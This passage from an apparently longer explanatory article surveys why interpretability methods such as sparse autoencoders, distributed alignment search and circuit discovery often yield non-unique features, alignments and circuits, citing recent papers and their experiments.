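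Their paper also distinguishes two kinds of identifiability that people often confuse. An encoding is statistically identifiable if every training run produces the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that produced the data, which requires further assumptions about those factors. A hundred training runs could therefore produce the same encoding in a middle layer without any direction in that layer representing French alone.

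## Why sparse autoencoders find different features in the same activations

Many different dictionaries of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use sparsity to select one. Sparsity sometimes selects the wrong dictionary, and it often doesn't single one out, so the features an SAE learns depend on its random initial weights.

### The objective

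An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation *h* into a code *z*, and a decoder, which turns the code into a reconstruction *ĥ*:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *e*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the offsets *e* and *b*. The columns of *D* are the dictionary vectors. Because of the ReLU, the SAE can add dictionary vectors but never subtract them. For each activation, the classic version has a loss of

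|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. This loss can be lowered without changing the reconstruction, because doubling a dictionary vector and halving its strength halves its penalty. SAEs usually prevent this by fixing every dictionary vector at length one, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty. A TopK SAE instead keeps the *k* largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

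To see why this should pick out the right features, suppose a network writes "French" as (1, 0) and "formal" as (0, 1). An informal French text then has the activation (1, 0). A dictionary with those two vectors needs one latent at strength 1, so the penalty (leaving out λ) is 1. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees gives the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). This dictionary can still rebuild (1, 0), but only with both latents at strength 0.71, which raises the penalty to 1.41. It can't rebuild (0, 1), because that would require subtracting the second vector, and latents can't be negative. So if most texts are either French or formal but not both, the correct dictionary has the lower loss.

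### How sparsity can favour merged latents

The argument fails for texts that are both French and formal, whose activation is (1, 1). The correct dictionary needs both latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. Suppose the SAE has room for a third, merged latent along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). That latent alone can rebuild the activation at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the merged latent gives a lower total loss. Training a TopK SAE similarly favours the merged latent, because it takes up one of the *k* places instead of two.

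In this example the network handles French and formality separately, so "formal French" isn't one of its features. But the merged latent would look like one, because it fires only on formal French texts and would be easy to label from them.

Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger SAE's representation is sparser, but it no longer separates colour from shape.

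They tested whether this happens in SAEs trained on GPT-2. They wanted to know whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. In one experiment they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller SAE was incomplete. Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

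Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of a large SAE. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each vector from about four latents on average. It split the vector for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, German, words starting with a capital E, and a few others. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives the canonical list of features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task.

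The evidence for incompleteness seems stronger than the evidence that the large SAE's latents are mere combinations. A network could have a genuine feature for Einstein and place it near its directions for science and Germany because the three call for similar predictions. A meta-SAE would split this feature just as it would split a combination. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance in the dictionary vectors unexplained, so the parts it found don't fully account for the latents.

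### Splitting and absorption

A broad latent in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which earlier work called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This split does little harm because both latents are easy to find and researchers can combine them.

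Feature absorption, which happens when one concept implies another, is more troublesome. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. If the first number in an activation stands for "starts with S" and the second for "short", then the word "short" has the activation (1, 1) and other words starting with S have (1, 0). The activation (0, 1) never occurs, so the SAE doesn't need a pure "short" vector and can replace it with the diagonal one. This lowers the penalty for "short" from 2 to 1.41 and, unlike in the French example, requires no spare latent. However, the "starts with S" latent then no longer fires on "short".

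Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged their directions in one latent, and the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present. The other two features were unaffected. They also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of setup, so better training wouldn't remove it.

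The "short" example comes from a real SAE, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents seemed to detect tokens starting with S well, but it didn't fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its vector pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Ablating this latent made the model worse at naming the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's vector, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

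Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity didn't get rid of it. They point out that this is a problem for using latents to track bias or deception. A latent might work on nearly all the examples a researcher looks at and still miss a particular kind of deception because the SAE has a more specific latent for it.

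### When a sparse code is unique

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple form of the classical condition under which sparsity leaves only one possible code. The condition uses the spark of the dictionary, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of vectors. A set is linearly dependent if one of its vectors is a weighted sum of the others. If every code has at most *m* active entries and the spark is greater than 2*m*, then each activation has only one such code.

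To prove this, suppose two codes *z* and *z*′ give the same activation. Then *Dz* = *Dz*′, so *D*(*z* − *z*′) = 0. Each code has at most *m* active entries, so their difference has at most 2*m*. If the codes differed, the dictionary vectors for those entries would be a linearly dependent set with at most 2*m* members. No such set exists, so the codes must be equal.

The dictionary with the merged latent fails this test. Its vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the last is a weighted sum of the other two, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active latent are unique because 3 is more than 2, but codes with two may not be, because 3 is less than 4. For example, (1, 1) has two codes. Any dictionary that contains a merged latent and both its parts fails in the same way, in any number of dimensions.

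Even a dictionary with tens of thousands of vectors can give unique codes. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and if the dictionary vectors point in random directions, any 768 of them are linearly independent. The spark is then 769, so codes with up to 384 active latents are unique. But features in language models are unlikely to point in random directions. If the features for a group of related concepts all lie in one plane, for example, any three of them are linearly dependent and the spark drops to 3.

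If one vector almost equals a weighted sum of two others, the condition may technically hold, but two very different codes give almost the same activation. SAEs only reconstruct activations approximately, so they can learn either code. For this reason, mathematicians usually require dictionary vectors that overlap very little. Barez and colleagues think a lot of overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models because the models' features are so closely related.

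So far this assumes that the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to find it too. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, apply an existing theorem to this case. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and reconstruct a suitable set of activations exactly with at most *k* active latents, they must be the same up to order and scale. Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs should therefore be consistent, because training pushes them towards these conditions.

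The theorem's conditions are demanding, however. Real SAEs leave some error, and for a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, the number of examples the theorem requires has more than 360 digits. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In a toy experiment with 16 true features, three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000.

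Even when the solution is unique, training may not find it. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations with 768 dimensions from random feature directions, with about 60 features active at a time, which easily meets the spark condition. With 3,072 true features, each equally common, SAEs with an L1 penalty and TopK SAEs both recovered the dictionary well. The average cosine similarity between the true and learned vectors was 0.98, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. With about 9,200 features, it fell to 0.78 for the L1 version and 0.23 for TopK. Recovery also got worse when some features were much more common than others, as they surely are in language. Choi and colleagues' redesigned method recovered nearly everything in the same settings, so the activations did contain the information the SAEs failed to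 recover.

Part of the problem is the encoder, which approximates the best code in a single step. In a test with 3,072 features, Choi and colleagues kept the L1 SAE's dictionary but searched for the best code for each activation separately. This raised the correlation between the recovered and true feature strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. A better search made little difference where the dictionary itself was badly wrong.

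### How much changes with the random seed

There is no list of true features for real activations, but researchers can check whether separate training runs produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair up the latents of the two SAEs. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired the same two latents, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

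By this measure, two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. These results don't seem to depend on how the latents were paired, since the share hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose instead compared each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE.

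Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict with about 87% accuracy which texts would activate it. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE could not have known that the citation latent was missing. Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

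Feature overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents to the dictionary or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose when they trained the SAEs for longer. Overlap was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences in features to the loss having many local minima, so that where training starts affects which minimum it reaches.

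EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, suggested in an earlier blog post about the work that absorption was partly responsible for the differences between seeds, since different patterns of absorption might give similar losses. In their later paper, Paulo and Belrose are more doubtful, because absorption tends to get worse with longer training, whereas agreement between seeds improves. They also found no absorption in these SAEs, though they note that the available test wasn't designed for SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

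### Whether careful training gives consistent dictionaries

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained several types of SAE on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents, and reported a consistency of 0.80 for the TopK version. This is the average cosine similarity of the paired latents, not the share of latents that match. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.4, the average would still be 0.80, although nearly a third of the latents would have no real counterpart. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose, studied a different part of the model, and chose the settings for each type of SAE that gave the most consistent results. The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to.

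Song and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose do disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, and observed that many latents in their L1 SAEs rarely fired and matched poorly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, agree with Paulo and Belrose. They compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, and estimated how often each latent would reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed. They counted a latent as stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. The table below includes JumpReLU, a type of SAE that learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

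| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the L1 version is much more stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. The L1 version also does better on Choi and colleagues' artificial data once the dictionary gets large. It's still unclear why Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking, though their choice of settings may be part of the reason.

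Song and colleagues' experiments also show why dictionary size matters. When they gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 true features, it recovered the true features well (an average similarity of 0.95), but SAEs trained from different seeds matched one another less well (0.77). When there are more latents than features, several latents can be reasonable matches for the same feature, and each run can learn a different selection. With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores were lower (0.75 and 0.60) because the SAE had to leave most features out.

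In language models, the same SAE may have both problems, with more latents than it needs for common concepts and too few for rare ones. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity between paired latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

Some of the disagreement comes from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It ended at 0.73, about 2.4 times the score for two random dictionaries. Random dictionaries score well above zero because the measure uses the best match among many vectors. On Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached more than four times the random level after enough training.

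SAE developers often judge training by reconstruction error, so they may well stop long before the dictionary has settled. But longer training probably won't eliminate the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

### What the unstable latents are

To examine how much these unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and compared each latent with those in the other 95 dictionaries. Most latents reappeared in nearly all of the other dictionaries or in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling, punctuation and word fragments.

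The researchers then removed latents from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than offset the unstable latents' lower firing rate. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

This is reassuring if the aim is to summarise a layer's overall behaviour, but less so for safety, where the important concept may be rare. A latent that fires on one text in a million barely affects an average over ordinary text, but it may be the one a researcher needs.

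Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable vectors in one dictionary lie in roughly the same region of activation space as those in another, so the unstable latents are not just noise. They suggest that different runs often learn different vectors to describe the same region. To check that this could happen, they built an artificial dictionary in 32 dimensions with 80 features in general positions and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is what we would expect from the spark condition, since any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

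In GPT-2, though, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable vectors effectively spread over about 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Runs can agree on a region of about 450 dimensions and still choose very different vectors within it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial example shows only one possible cause of instability. Paulo and Belrose mention another, which is that different runs may approximate a curved feature with different sets of straight directions.

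### Interpretable latents from random networks

If separate runs produce different dictionaries, it is risky to choose between them by how easy their latents are to understand, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent from example texts, then used the description to judge which marked tokens activated the latent. Latents received high interpretability scores when these judgments were accurate.

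Latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones, especially for the larger models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, so that nothing about the word carried over from one text to the next. Scores in this control fell almost to chance.

The control suggests a simple explanation. A random network hasn't learned anything, but it still gives the same word similar activations each time, and an SAE can pick that up. A latent that fires on one particular word is very easy to describe. The latents of random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. The usual score doesn't measure this difference.

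Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds is a useful check on whether an SAE has found something the network learned, and it works better than interpretability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the latents that were stable across seeds disappeared, but many latents still got high interpretability scores.

Agreement between seeds doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features, because merging and absorption come from the objective itself and can happen in the same way with every seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies, including Leask and colleagues', found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds in smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty. In SAEs of this type, Leask and colleagues also found latents that seem to combine simpler ones.

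## Why intervention tests accept many explanations

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features without any hypothesis about what the network does with them. They can also start from a hypothesis by writing down a simple algorithm that would solve the task, then using interventions to test whether the network goes through the same steps. Quite different explanations can pass this test, even though it sounds much stricter than checking how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. If researchers allow any invertible translation between the activations and the algorithm's variables, then in theory every algorithm that solves the task passes.

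### Testing an algorithm against a network

Psychologists study abstract reasoning in children and animals with a task called hierarchical equality. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or differ within both. In symbols, the answer is (*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄). The answer is true for "circle, circle, star, star" and "circle, square, star, moon", but false for "circle, circle, star, moon". An obvious algorithm computes *p*, whether the first two objects match, and *q*, whether the last two match, then checks whether *p* and *q* agree.

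A neural network could give all the right answers without computing *p* or *q*. Causal abstraction is the claim that an algorithm describes a network because interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, test this claim with interchange interventions, which use two inputs. Suppose the base input is "circle, circle, star, moon", so *p* is true, *q* is false and the answer is false. In the source input, "square, star, moon, moon", *p* is false. If we run the algorithm on the base input but replace *p* with its value from the source input, it compares false with false and answers "true".

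To do the same in the network, a researcher runs it on the source input and records the part of the activation that supposedly stores *p*. They then run the network on the base input, overwriting that part with the recorded values. If the algorithm describes the network, the output should switch to "true". The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

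The hard part is finding where the network stores *p*. Geiger and colleagues use a two-neuron network to show how looking at single neurons can mislead. The network checks whether both of its inputs are true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the input by 20 degrees and answers "true" if the two resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8. The input (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer is "true". The input (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94), and the answer is "false".

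Suppose a researcher guesses that the first neuron stores the first input. Copying its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should change the output to "true". But the activation becomes (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is only 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". If the researcher rotates both activations back by 20 degrees, copies the first number, and then undoes the rotation, the network outputs "true", so the algorithm was right but the researcher had looked for its variables along the wrong axes.

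Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds such rotations automatically. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the remaining dimensions are for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. DAS then performs many interchange interventions in the rotated space and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed. The rotation is the alignment map, the invertible function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables.

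On hierarchical equality, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%, and Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network computes *p* and *q*. They also found that a perfect score can be misleading. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS again reached 100%, this time for an algorithm with one variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the part of the activation assigned to this variable could be split in two, with one part for each word. The model had stored the two words there, and a later layer could still work out the relation between them, so the IIA was the same as if the model had stored the relation itself.

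### Why any algorithm can match any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the alignment map must be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
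2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own dimension, in the right order, with at least one dimension to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold for nearly all tokens in practice.

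The proof constructs the alignment map in two steps. The first covers the activations that occur when the network runs normally. The map turns each activation into a list of numbers, each of which is enough to identify the input. The proof assigns one of these numbers to *p*. This number determines *p*, because once we know the input we can check whether *x*₁ equals *x*₂. But it also determines *q*, *x*₁, and anything else that can be computed from the input, so it could just as well represent a variable from a different algorithm.

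The second step covers interventions, in which a researcher copies the number for *p* from the source list into the base list. This produces a mixed list that never occurs in a normal run, but the map still has to translate it back into an activation. The mixed list identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the intervention. The map can therefore be built to translate the list into an unused activation that leads the network to give the same answer. There are always enough unused activations, because activations are real numbers and there are far more of those than mixed lists.

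In this construction, the alignment map looks up the answer and sets the network's activation to one that produces it, so the later layers never compare *p* with *q*. Matching a different algorithm would only require a different lookup table.

Sutter and colleagues liken this to an extreme form of overfitting, because the map depends on perfect knowledge of the network and of every input. The theorem guarantees that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The proof also needs activations with unlimited precision, which no computer has. The maps researchers can train could therefore have been too weak to undermine intervention tests much.

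### High scores for networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues tested this first on hierarchical equality, using a small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They compared alignment maps based on groups of neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear. With rotations, the match with the *p*-and-*q* algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the first two. With the non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. A researcher who used only rotations might well conclude that the network had finished using *p* and *q* by the third layer, but the non-linear results remove the evidence for that conclusion.

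They then replaced the trained network with one that had random weights. The best run with the most powerful map still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The second task was indirect object identification, a common test in which a language model must complete a text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records which name is repeated, and it answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task.

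With non-linear maps, IIA was near-perfect for randomly initialised versions of all four models. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the trained versions of the two smaller models, although less accurately. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases. If a network can't do the task but gives the right answers after the interventions, the ability must come from the alignment map.

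Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm for hierarchical equality that copies *x*₁ and does all the comparisons in a later step. By the theorem, some map should match it to the network perfectly, but the IIA stayed near 50% for every kind of map. The non-linear map fitted more than 99% of its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but less than 55% when there were 1.28 million, probably because it was too small to hold the lookup table. So tests with the maps people use in practice can reject an algorithm, but the rejection may reflect the size of the map rather than anything about the network.

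### Allowing only linear maps

The natural reply is to go back to rotations, which are linear. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support. They followed the largest of the four Pythia models through training, and it began to learn the task around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout, even before training began. Smaller non-linear maps reached a perfect score later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as it should in a good test. However, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so part of their score may have come from the maps themselves.

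An experiment with known algorithms is more convincing. The task was to compute

((*x*₁ = *x*₂) and (*x*₃ = *x*₄)) or ((*x*₃ = *x*₄) and (*x*₅ = *x*₆))

One algorithm computes the two halves and combines them with "or". Another computes whether *x*₃ equals *x*₄ and whether at least one of the other two pairs is equal, then combines these results with "and". Both always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then measured the IIA of both algorithms in each network. With rotations, the algorithm a network had been trained to use scored 100%, while the wrong one scored only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the right and wrong algorithms both scored close to 100%.

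However, the training method put the algorithm's variables on fixed groups of neurons, so the encoding was linear by design. If a network stored *p* along a curve, a rotation might fail to find it, and the researcher would reject the correct algorithm. A more powerful, non-linear map might find *p*, but such maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting the maps to linear ones is therefore reasonable only to the extent that trained networks encode concepts linearly.

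Even a tight restriction may leave several possible maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that can't make a vector longer, and notes that more than one valid alignment map can exist between a given network and algorithm.

Interpretability researchers have already had this argument about probes. A powerful enough probe can detect almost any concept in almost any activations, even those of an untrained network, because the activations retain nearly all the information in the input. Some concluded that probes should be simple. Others replied that the most powerful probe is best for measuring how much information the activations contain.

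Sutter and colleagues list several attempts at a compromise, none of which settled the matter. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control in which the probe must also learn arbitrary labels. If it learns those just as well, its success with the real concept probably reflects memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues reported a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, and Voita and Titov measured how concisely one can describe the labels using the activations.

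Many researchers turned to interventions because a probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. But researchers train alignment maps too, and a powerful enough map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, just as a powerful probe can. Researchers who use interventions therefore still have to decide how powerful the map should be.

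### Testing the map on new inputs

If the trouble comes from overfitting, we could require the map to work on inputs unlike its training data too. The main experiment on indirect object identification used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names. Sutter and colleagues repeated it on the largest Pythia model with test names that hadn't appeared in training. Even the non-linear maps now failed on the model with random weights, but on the trained model they still had a perfect IIA, and the linear maps had a fairly high one.

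This is the best evidence that one can use powerful maps without finding algorithms everywhere, but it comes from one model and one task. The choice of new inputs also matters. In the experiment with the two known algorithms, the test inputs were freshly drawn random numbers, and the non-linear maps still gave near-perfect scores to the algorithm that the network hadn't been trained to use. Testing on held-out ordinary examples is therefore not enough. The test has to change something the map might have memorised, such as the names, and it may not be obvious in advance what that is.

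The experiment with new names distinguishes a network that can do the task from one that can't. That is easier than distinguishing between two algorithms that both give the right answers, so this experiment also doesn't show that only one algorithm would pass.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible explanation of certain kinds. Its alignment maps were also much stricter than rotations, because each variable had to correspond to a particular group of neurons. If powerful maps were the only problem, we would expect few explanations to pass the tests.

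The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For instance, a circuit can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

Researchers can look for the explanation in two ways. In the first, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. In this network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. An interpretation of a circuit assigns a logic gate to every neuron, and it is consistent if each gate fits how that neuron's activation depends on its inputs. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations.

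A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes "or", but if we count only 2 as "on", it computes "and". Both interpretations describe the neuron's activations perfectly.

DAS uses the second strategy, "what-then-where", in which the researcher starts with an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways of computing XOR that could fit in a network of this depth, and tested two of them. Both matched the network with an IIA of 100%, in a total of 159 different ways, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

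When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The counts for the first strategy are too low because the researchers left out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons.

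Some of these explanations hardly differ from one another. If ten connections have no effect on the output, a circuit can include or leave out each of them, which alone gives 1,024 circuits that work the same way. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove many such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation either. They also ask why we should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron. The two different algorithms that both had a perfect IIA are harder to dismiss as duplicates.

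XOR is also unusually easy to explain in several ways. Apart from small amounts of noise, it has only four possible inputs, so very few interventions could show an explanation to be wrong. Harder tasks should rule out more explanations, and Méloux and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although it stopped falling significantly after four gates.

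They also tried a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. More realistic data didn't remove the problem, but those layers were as narrow as those in the toy networks, and telling two digits apart isn't much harder than computing a logic gate.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, looked for the conditions that produce these extra circuits, again in small networks trained on logic tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness, but task difficulty was a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits grew, so a network can have many circuits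 but a single underlying mechanism.

### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can run a search several times and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". The researchers built five sets of sequences, one for each of four token frequency levels, from rare to common, and one mixed. They ran the search three times for each model and set, which gave 75 circuits.

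Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common tokens, with larger circuits for the rare ones. These differences don't show that the models have separate mechanisms for the two. When the team tested every circuit on every set of tokens, the connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches on the same set gave different circuits.

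Their explanation is that the model has redundant routes for the same information. The search tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal does the most damage. When two routes can replace each other, a tiny difference in the data can decide which one the search keeps.

A test that finds no difference might be insensitive, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules that did rely on different components. Their method detected the difference. It could still have missed very small effects in the Pythia models. The study also didn't examine the features inside a component, so it could have missed differences there.

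Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient. A circuit is a list of connections, but many studies test it with all the outgoing connections of its components kept in place, including those that the search had removed. In the team's experiments, keeping these extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem to explain a behaviour that its listed connections can't produce on their own.

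These results are more encouraging for interpretability than the counts from tiny networks. Two research groups that report different circuits for the same behaviour may still have found the same mechanism. But the circuit diagrams alone can't show whether they have, and a researcher who treats every connection as meaningful will be wrong about many of them.

### Which re-encodings leave an explanation intact

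Some differences between explanations may be harmless. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows exactly which ones are when the differences come from re-encoding a network's features. The paper assumes that each concept has its own block of dimensions, which doesn't overlap with any other concept's block. A researcher intervenes on a concept by setting its whole block to fixed values.

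They proved that a re-encoding preserves every explanation of this form exactly when it does nothing except apply an invertible function within each block and move dimensions to new positions. The function can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, if *p* has a block of eight dimensions, a second network could scramble those eight numbers in any reversible way. An intervention on the whole block would still mean the same thing, provided the researcher translates the values into the new encoding.

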